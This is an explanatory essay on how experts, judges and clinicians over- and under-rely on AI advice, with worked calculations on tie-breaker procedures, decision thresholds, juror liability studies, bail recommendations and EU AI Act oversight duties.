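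The scoring probably exaggerates the dermatologists' stubbornness. Ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 when the AI's correct rating was 80 got no credit. But this can't explain most of a 14-point gap. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. In a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, instead saw each case and the AI's recommendation together. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, even though they learned the right answer after every case. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some of them accepted advice they had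 doubts about. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute their different results to this order alone. The researchers also did not verify the clinicians' credentials.

The same group can make both mistakes. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams. Each team gave a first answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The teams missed correct suggestions (3.9%) more often than they were misled by wrong ones (1.7%). In 5.5% of cases, they reached the right answer although neither they nor the AI systems had it at first. No rule for choosing between the existing answers could have done that.

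### Wrong amount or wrong cases?

To separate reliance that is wrong in amount from reliance in the wrong cases, the framework by Guo and colleagues compares four scores:

- R₀ is the score from always following whichever party is more accurate.
- R is the best score available to someone who uses all the information in each case.
- Rₘ is the best score available to someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person but chooses those cases perfectly, given the same information.
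- B is the real person's score.

The losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀)

The invented expert overrode the AI in 11 of 26 disagreements and finished with 89 correct answers. Suppose again that the expert had private information in six disagreements and was right in five of those, but in only three of the other 20. An expert who had to override 11 times would do best to override in those six and any five others.

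| Overrides | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|
| None (R₀) | 90 |
| The six with private information (R) | 94 |
| Those six and five others (Rₘ) | 90.5 on average |
| The 11 the expert chose (B) | 89 |

The expert fell five answers short of the best possible score, losing 3.5 by overriding the AI too often and 1.5 by choosing the wrong cases to override. Private information could have added four answers, so the losses are 0.875 and 0.375 of that possible gain. They add up to more than 1 because the expert did worse than someone who always followed the AI.

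Guo and colleagues suggest that people who misjudge the AI's accuracy may need to be told what it is, whereas people who pick the wrong cases may need better information about each case or more reason to study it. The dermatologists' main problem was that they switched to the AI's answer too rarely. Always switching would have gained them 15 points. They already knew the AI's accuracy, but they may not have known that their own was only 64% on these images.

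### Changing how one person takes the advice

When people judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence their first reading, and they can keep the record described earlier. However, they may then cling to their first judgement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) raise this risk in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and also point out that many real jobs have no separate step in which the person decides alone.

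Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people pause, for example by delaying the advice or making them think before they can accept it. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports that these designs reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A pause might therefore have helped the mammogram readers, but it would probably have made the dermatologists ignore even more good advice.

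Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Also seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

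The researchers then tried logic questions from a law school admission test, with 20 people in each group. They chose questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With its probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
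| With an explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With an explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. One plausible reason is that a reader can check a written argument against the text of a logic question, but can't easily check a description of a visual pattern. The groups were small, though, and even with the best explanations people corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors.

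Higher accuracy alone would not have shown that these explanations improved people's judgement. An expert who followed the invented AI in a random share γ of their disagreements would get 80 + 10γ answers right. An explanation that raised γ from 58% to 90% would add about three correct answers without helping the expert recognise any errors. If the AI were less accurate than the expert, the same explanation would reduce the number of correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often people follow the AI separately from how good their decisions are.

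People may also judge explanations by the wrong features. The quiz teams in the study by Gor and colleagues abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, and neither feature predicted whether the AI was right.

Another option is to show the person a second opinion next to the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. When a second opinion always appeared, over-reliance fell and under-reliance rose, with no significant change in accuracy. It made no difference whether people were told the opinion came from another person or another AI. The second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right, which gave people a reason to reject good advice.

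In the third experiment, people could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Because these people chose to ask, they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison didn't account for.

A second AI can also reinforce a mistake. When one AI repeated a quiz team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. As the earlier calculations showed, an AI's agreement with a team is weak evidence if the two tend to make the same errors.

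### Letting a second person break the tie

All of these methods leave the decision with someone who has already taken a side. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies an alternative called a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without advice, and that answer is final.

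They compared it with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. Four were medical, with dermatologists judging skin lesions and endoscopists judging growths in the bowel. The others covered deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. To simulate the procedure, they paired people who had judged the same case without advice and used one of them as the tie-breaker.

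The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The procedure required a second human judgement in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came from cases where the AI and the first person disagreed. The AI correctly contradicted the first person in 21% of all cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. People who received the advice themselves followed it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but against it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers lost more to the AI's errors, but the AI was right more often than wrong when it disagreed with the first person.

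Tie-breakers were hardly better at telling the two apart. Berger and colleagues measure this ability with a standard formula from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of correct AI answers that people side with, F is the share of wrong ones they side with, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means people cannot distinguish right from wrong advice. From the pooled rates, d′ is 0.43 for people taking advice and 0.48 for tie-breakers. The main difference is that the AI's answer prevailed in about 64% of disagreements when a tie-breaker decided, compared with 29% without one. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the procedure mainly corrected the amount of reliance.

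The tie-breaker procedure usually did better than people who received explanations with the advice. Four of the datasets included such people, and the explanations took 16 different forms. The procedure did better in 11 of those comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than a coin toss.

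The procedure's benefit depends on the tie-breaker's skill. The researchers divided people in five of the datasets into low, middle and high performers. With a high performer as tie-breaker, the procedure beat ordinary advice by 17 points when the first person was a low performer and by 5.6 points when the first person was also a high performer. With a low performer as tie-breaker, the procedure did slightly worse than ordinary advice. A department with few senior radiologists could therefore reserve them for disagreements.

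### Would always taking the AI's side have done as well?

The obvious alternative is to accept the AI's answer in every disagreement, which requires no second person. The formula for the tie-breaker procedure shows when that would be better. With a and h as the accuracies of the AI and the first person, t as the tie-breaker's, and independent errors,

accuracy = ah + t[a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The first term is the share of cases where the AI and the first person are both right, and the square brackets contain the share where they disagree. For the invented pair and a second expert who is also right 80% of the time, the result is 0.72 + 0.80 × 0.26, or 92.8%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. A majority vote of three such experts would get 89.6% and need an average of 2.32 human judgements per case, compared with 1.26 for the tie-breaker procedure.

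In the 26 disagreements, the AI is right 69% of the time, so a tie-breaker is worth consulting only if they do better than that. If both experts are equally accurate and all errors are independent, this condition becomes

a/(1 − a) < [h/(1 − h)]²

An expert who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. Squaring those odds for two such experts gives 16 to 1, or about 94%, so the tie-breaker improves on the AI only if the AI is less accurate than that. With a 95% accurate AI, the procedure would get 94.4% of cases right, and the department would be paying for extra readings that lowered its accuracy.

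The tie-breaker procedure helps less in practice, because hard cases are overrepresented among real disagreements. In the earlier mix, the AI is right on 95% of easy scans and 70% of hard ones, and each expert is right on 85% and 60%. The procedure gets 91.1% of that mix right, so its lead over the AI shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 1.1.

In the ten datasets, the lead disappears altogether. Combining the pooled rates gives these approximate results per 100 cases:

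| Who settles the 34 disagreements | Right in disagreements | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, without advice | 13 | 69 |
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 17.5 | 73.5 |
| A second person | 21 | 77 |
| Always the AI | 21 | 77 |

So on average, always taking the AI's side would have been just as accurate. (The gap of 3.5 points between the second and third rows is smaller than the measured 4.45 because the rates are rounded and come from separate statistical models.) By the formula, the tie-breaker procedure would have been right in about 81% of cases if errors had been independent. But tie-breakers were right much less often when the AI was wrong, which suggests the same cases were hard for everyone.

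An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. In six datasets, the procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. In all six, the procedure was less accurate than the AI alone, even where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person.

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. For the hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time, the formula puts the tie-breaker procedure's accuracy at only about 70%. But in the datasets where people with advice already beat the AI, the tie-breaker procedure beat it by more than they did. A department can find out which situation it is in by checking whether its second readers are right in more of the disagreements than the AI is.

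The tie-breaker still has a practical advantage when the two options are equally accurate. Always taking the AI's side would require people to give up their own judgement in a third of all cases, which they rarely did in the experiments. It would also mean that no human had independently reached the final answer in those cases, which some hospitals and courts would not accept.

With the earlier figures for head scans, the procedure would find about 17.4 of 20 bleeds, slightly fewer than the AI's 18, but raise about five false alarms instead of eight. The department can change the balance between missed bleeds and false alarms by adjusting the AI's threshold. With a lower threshold, the AI would flag more scans and the procedure would catch more bleeds. If the AI flagged every scan, the final answer would be "bleed" whenever either human saw one, and if it flagged none, only when both did.

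### When nobody disagrees

In 2022, the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel had already proposed a similar procedure for medicine, called the rule of disagreement. The AI gives a second opinion on a physician's diagnosis, and the physician consults a human colleague only if the AI disagrees. Kempt and Nagel wanted to keep most of the AI's efficiency while making clear who is responsible for a contested diagnosis. The results from the ten datasets support using the rule rather than letting the physician settle the disagreement alone.

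However, under this rule no tie-breaker checks the cases where the AI and the first person agree, and some of those agreed answers are wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases across the ten datasets, so the pooled rates imply that it and the first person agreed on the right answer in about 56 of 100 cases and on a wrong one in about 10. Roughly 15% of the agreed answers were therefore wrong.

Sending every agreed case to a second reader would not solve this. When the hypothetical pair agree and their errors are independent, they are wrong 2.7% of the time. If a second expert who is right 80% of the time contradicts them, the chance that they were wrong rises only to about 10%. Even if the pair share enough errors to be wrong in 7.3% of agreed cases, that chance rises only to 24%. Most of the second expert's objections would be mistakes, so an objection justifies another scan rather than a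 change of diagnosis.

The random sample of agreed cases recommended earlier can still measure how often agreement is wrong, if a later scan settles the answer. It can also keep the tie-breakers independent. The tie-breakers in the ten datasets did not know that anyone had disagreed, but in a hospital, a request for a second reading would reveal the disagreement. If the department mixes agreed cases with the disputed ones and hides both earlier answers, the tie-breaker cannot tell which cases were disputed.

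### Choosing which cases get advice or a second reader

Advice also takes time to consider, especially when it contradicts what the expert has just concluded. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) proposes that an AI should advise only when the likely improvement justifies the time. The system it describes learns where a particular expert tends to be wrong, how confident the expert is and how readily they accept advice, and it withholds advice that would probably not help.

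A simple calculation shows why the expert's behaviour matters. If the expert's decision to switch does not depend on whether the AI is right, the expected gain from contradicting them is

gain = chance of switching × (chance the AI is right − chance the expert is right)

For the invented expert, who switches 58% of the time, this is 0.58 × (0.69 − 0.31) ≈ 0.22, or one extra correct answer for every four or five contradictions. If the expert switched only 10% of the time, it would take about 26 contradictions to gain one correct answer. At several minutes per contradiction, that may not be worthwhile on routine cases.

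In simulations based on real data, this selective approach added more value than conventional advisers, some of which left the simulated experts worse off than they had been alone. However, the AI may withhold correct advice because the expert would probably reject it, which would be hard to defend for a possible bleed. Users may also take silence for an all-clear, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done, so the screen should distinguish "no advice" from "nothing found". The earlier fact-checking experiment suggested a different selective approach, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest.

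The best evidence from real patients comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women, whose final results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The second reading therefore depended on the estimated risk, whether or not anyone had disagreed.

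*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the main results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The arrangement also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The main danger was that a single radiologist, reassured by a low score, would miss cancers that a second reader would have caught. Such cancers would tend to appear between screenings. Their rate under the new arrangement was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This suggests that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse on this measure, but does not show that it was better.

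Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms in that time. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have done any harm. The trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, and it tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme.

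## From a probability to a decision someone must answer for

In the earlier example of a disease that affects 1% of patients, a patient whom the AI flags and the expert clears has a 1.9% chance of being ill, so the expert is almost certainly right. But the decision to order a biopsy also depends on how bad it would be to miss the disease or to do a biopsy on a healthy patient.

### When to act on a flag that is probably wrong

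Let p be the probability that the patient is ill. If the expert orders a biopsy, the possible mistake is a false alarm, which harms a healthy patient. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If the expert does nothing, the possible mistake is a miss, and the expected cost is p × C(miss). The biopsy is the better choice when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

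The right-hand side is the action threshold. When both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the expert should act on the more probable answer. If a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and the expert should order the biopsy even though the flag is almost certainly wrong. If a miss is 20 times worse, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the expert should not order it.

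Few people can say offhand how many times worse one harm is than another, but counting patients makes the question easier. Among the 20,000 patients in that example, the AI alone flagged 1,917, of whom 36 were ill and 1,881 healthy. Doing a biopsy on everyone in this group would mean about 52 unnecessary biopsies for each ill patient found. An expert who would accept that trade should investigate these flags. The patient, who has to undergo the biopsy, may see the trade differently from the doctor.

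An expert can therefore disagree with the AI and still act on its flag. A radiologist who thinks a bleed is unlikely can write that in the report and order a second scan anyway. If missing a bleed is 20 times worse than an unnecessary scan, the second scan is justified whenever the probability of a bleed is above 4.8%.

With a threshold that low, the exact probability often doesn't matter. In the earlier example, an expert who gave the AI's flag too little weight put the chance of a bleed at 34% instead of 69%, but either figure justifies a second scan. A small error can change the decision when the probability is near the threshold, as with the patient who had a 1.9% chance of disease.

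### When to find out more first

The expert may also be able to order a simpler test before deciding on a biopsy. Suppose a blood test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent of the AI's and the expert's. If all 1,917 patients took it, it would be positive for about 32 of the 36 who are ill and 188 of the 1,881 who are healthy. The table gives the total loss under each policy, counting one unnecessary biopsy as 1 and leaving out the blood test itself.

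| Policy | If a miss is 20 times worse | If a miss is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy for everyone | 1,881 | 1,881 |
| Biopsy for no one | 720 | 3,600 |
| Blood test, then biopsy if positive | 260 | 548 |

The value of information is the expected harm of the best choice without it, minus the expected harm of the best choice with it. If a miss is 20 times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, the blood test reduces expected harm from 720 to 260, or by 0.24 per patient. The test is then worth doing if its price, discomfort and delay together are less than about a quarter as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a miss is 100 times worse, that limit rises to 0.70. So a blood test may be worth doing even when a flag doesn't justify a biopsy.

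Information is useful for a decision only if some result would change that decision. Here, a positive blood test raises the chance of disease from 1.9% to about 15%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.2%. With a biopsy threshold of either 4.8% or 1%, the expert would order a biopsy after a positive test but not after a negative one. If a miss were 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the blood test would be useless because the expert would order a biopsy whatever the result.

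Delay can be the biggest drawback of checking further. Having a second reader look at a head scan within ten minutes does the patient little harm, but waiting until the next morning for a repeat scan could be disastrous if there is a bleed.

### What jurors make of an ignored flag

So far, we have counted only harms to patients. The doctor may also worry about a lawsuit, which a missed disease is more likely to lead to than an unnecessary biopsy is. Suppose a miss is 20 times worse for patients, but the fear of being sued makes the doctor treat it as 60 times worse. The doctor's threshold drops from 4.8% to 1.6%. The doctor is now practicing defensive medicine, and all 1,917 patients have a biopsy that they should not have had, judged by their own interests.

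In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's flag affects a radiologist's legal risk. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version mentioned no AI. In the other four, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told how often the AI was wrong.

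When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The bleed case shows what the flag added:

| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% |
| No mention of AI | About 56% |
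| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Compared with having no AI, the radiologist did about 17 percentage points worse when the AI correctly flagged the bleed, a difference too large to attribute to chance in groups of this size. The six-point improvement when the AI also missed the bleed could easily be chance.

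The false omission rate in the last row is the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. This figure helped the radiologist, which is a little surprising because an AI that sometimes misses bleeds provides weaker support for an all-clear. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn otherwise.

When a radiologist has contradicted a flag, the relevant figure is the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false alarms. Participants who learned how often the AI was wrong were less likely to side with the patient in this situation too. This was reasonable, because in the earlier example of a rare disease, 98% of the flags that the expert contradicted were false alarms. Jurors who heard only that the AI is 90% accurate might well conclude that the doctor had ignored a warning with a 90% chance of being right. Jurors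 also see a biased sample of overrides, since patients don't sue when a radiologist was right to ignore a flag.

How the radiologist works also affects the verdict. In a second study by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

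The second radiologist looked twice and also formed a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show which of these impressed the jurors. It also doesn't show that reading twice catches more bleeds, because the radiologist missed this one either way. A first reading without the AI takes extra time, but it is already worthwhile as a record of the radiologist's own accuracy, and it now seems to offer some legal protection as well.

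Participants in both studies responded to a written case, not a trial with witnesses, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. But real verdicts would be hard to study, because most malpractice cases settle out of court and the others can take years.

People other than jurors also judge a doctor more favourably when the AI agreed. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore put the same case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. A cancer patient was harmed after receiving either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably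 careful doctors could have made the same decision.

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. However, a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so this comparison mixes two things. Sorting the ratings by the dose the patient received separates them:

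| Who judged | Standard dose: AI agreed | Standard dose: AI disagreed | Non-standard dose: AI agreed | Non-standard dose: AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor higher when the AI had recommended it. Four of the six differences were statistically significant, though all were under one point. Even so, a doctor who reads these studies would reasonably conclude that agreeing with the AI is safer.

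### A recommendation as cover

Bail hearings in Kentucky provide evidence that this kind of protection changes real decisions. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant rated low or moderate risk by a checklist of risk factors. Court officers could already tell judges the rating over the phone, and it was calculated the same way as before, so the recommendation should have made little difference if it only conveyed information.

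Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Release without money bail became about 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants than it would otherwise have been, judging by the trend for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Some of that increase may be due to another part of the law, which required judges to consider the rating. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an increase of 30–40% due to the recommendation itself, for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Release also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and judges can't have learned much about them from a low rating.

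Albright explains this with a model much like the action threshold. A judge who releases someone without money bail looks bad if that person commits a new crime or fails to appear in court. If the judge keeps the person in jail, nobody can show that it was unnecessary. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame for any misconduct with the legislature, so the judge will accept a higher risk of it before requiring money bail.

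The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, or followed the default. They probably weren't avoiding paperwork, because overriding the recommendation only required giving the officer a reason such as "flight risk". In the latest abstract, Albright says more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

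A recommendation contains a value judgement as well as a prediction, so following recommendations more often is not necessarily an improvement, even though 90% of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Kentucky, a checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, and the state recommended release for anyone below 14, which covered 90% of cases. Judges had previously released only 32% without money bail. The state could have matched that rate using the same scores by setting the cut-off at about 4.

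Pressure can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often doesn't seem to have improved their decisions.

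### Should the law shield doctors?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the policy would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for the harm its errors cause.

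The case for a shield is strongest where the doctor could not have prevented the mistake. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. It might also misjudge how urgent a case is before any doctor sees the patient. If the hospital requires everyone to use the system, the doctor cannot decline it. Yet Johns Hopkins researchers quoted in the earlier Axios report on mock juries found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

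Contracts can also protect the vendor. After a death in Alabama, a lawsuit over software that screened for heart abnormalities failed against the developer because the software's licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework, published shortly before the November call, targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which settle in advance who pays if someone sues.

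One argument against the shield is that it would cover only one of the two mistakes. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation could blame the AI product for the patient's injury, but a doctor who overrides a correct one could not, and mock jurors already treat that second doctor more harshly. The shield would make the difference larger, and the Kentucky results suggest that people respond to such differences. Doctors would have less reason to override an AI when they have information it lacks, which is when an override is most useful.

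Injured patients might also have nobody to claim from if the law protected doctors while licences like the one in Alabama still protected developers. The AMA's proposals on insurance and vendor responsibility are meant to prevent this, but they would have to pass together with the shield for doctors.

It is also unclear whether doctors need a liability shield to use AI. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier, since people judged doctors no more harshly for accepting even non-standard advice than for rejecting it. That addresses the worry that liability stops doctors from following AI, but it doesn't help doctors who rightly disagree with the AI. They would benefit more from a rule that protects any careful decision, whether or not it matches the AI's advice. In principle, the law in both countries already works this way, because the legal standard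 is what a competent doctor would have done with the knowledge available at the time. But it is hard to get people to apply that standard once they know the AI was right.

### What EU law asks of the person in charge

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance on high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and some tools that assist judges. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

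These duties do not apply yet. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a course on AI did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Article 14 also mentions automation bias but not the opposite failure, rejecting correct advice. A warning about automation bias would not have helped the dermatologists who ignored most of the AI's correct suggestions.

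The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy. This should make a published error rate easier to find.

### What to write down

A disputed case needs a fuller entry than the four-column record described earlier, and the user should complete it before the outcome is known. Two entries for the invented expert might look like this:

| | Overriding the AI | Following the AI |
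|---|---|---|
| First judgement, before seeing the AI's answer | No bleed, 80% sure | No bleed, 80% sure |
| AI's answer and version | Bleed, version 3.2 | Bleed, version 3.2 |
| What the second look found | A bright spot where the AI marked one | A faint bright area, easy to overlook |
| What the user knew that the AI did not | The same spot is on a scan from 2024 | Nothing |
| Chance of a bleed, all things considered | About 2% | About 70% |
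| Action and reason | No second scan: below the 4.8% threshold | Urgent second scan: far above the threshold |
| Who else knows | The emergency doctor, who will call if symptoms worsen | The emergency doctor and the neurosurgeon on call |

A colleague can check a reason like the old scan, but not "flight risk" or its medical equivalent, "clinical judgement". Nobody could tell from a hundred entries like those which overrides had been worthwhile. A decision to follow the AI needs a reason too. If the AI's advice is the only reason, the entry should record that, so the department can count how often it turned out to be good enough.

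Separating the probability from the action lets a reviewer assess each one. If the patient in the first column turns out to have a bleed, the reviewer can ask whether 2% was a reasonable estimate and whether 4.8% was a reasonable threshold. The bleed alone doesn't answer either question, since two in every hundred such patients would have one even if the estimate were perfect.

A note about a dismissed flag might help the other side in court, which may worry some doctors, but leaving the note out is unlikely to hide the flag because the software usually keeps its own log. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Without a note, the log would show that the AI gave a warning and that the radiologist reported no bleed, but not that the radiologist had looked again and found the same spot on a scan from 2024.
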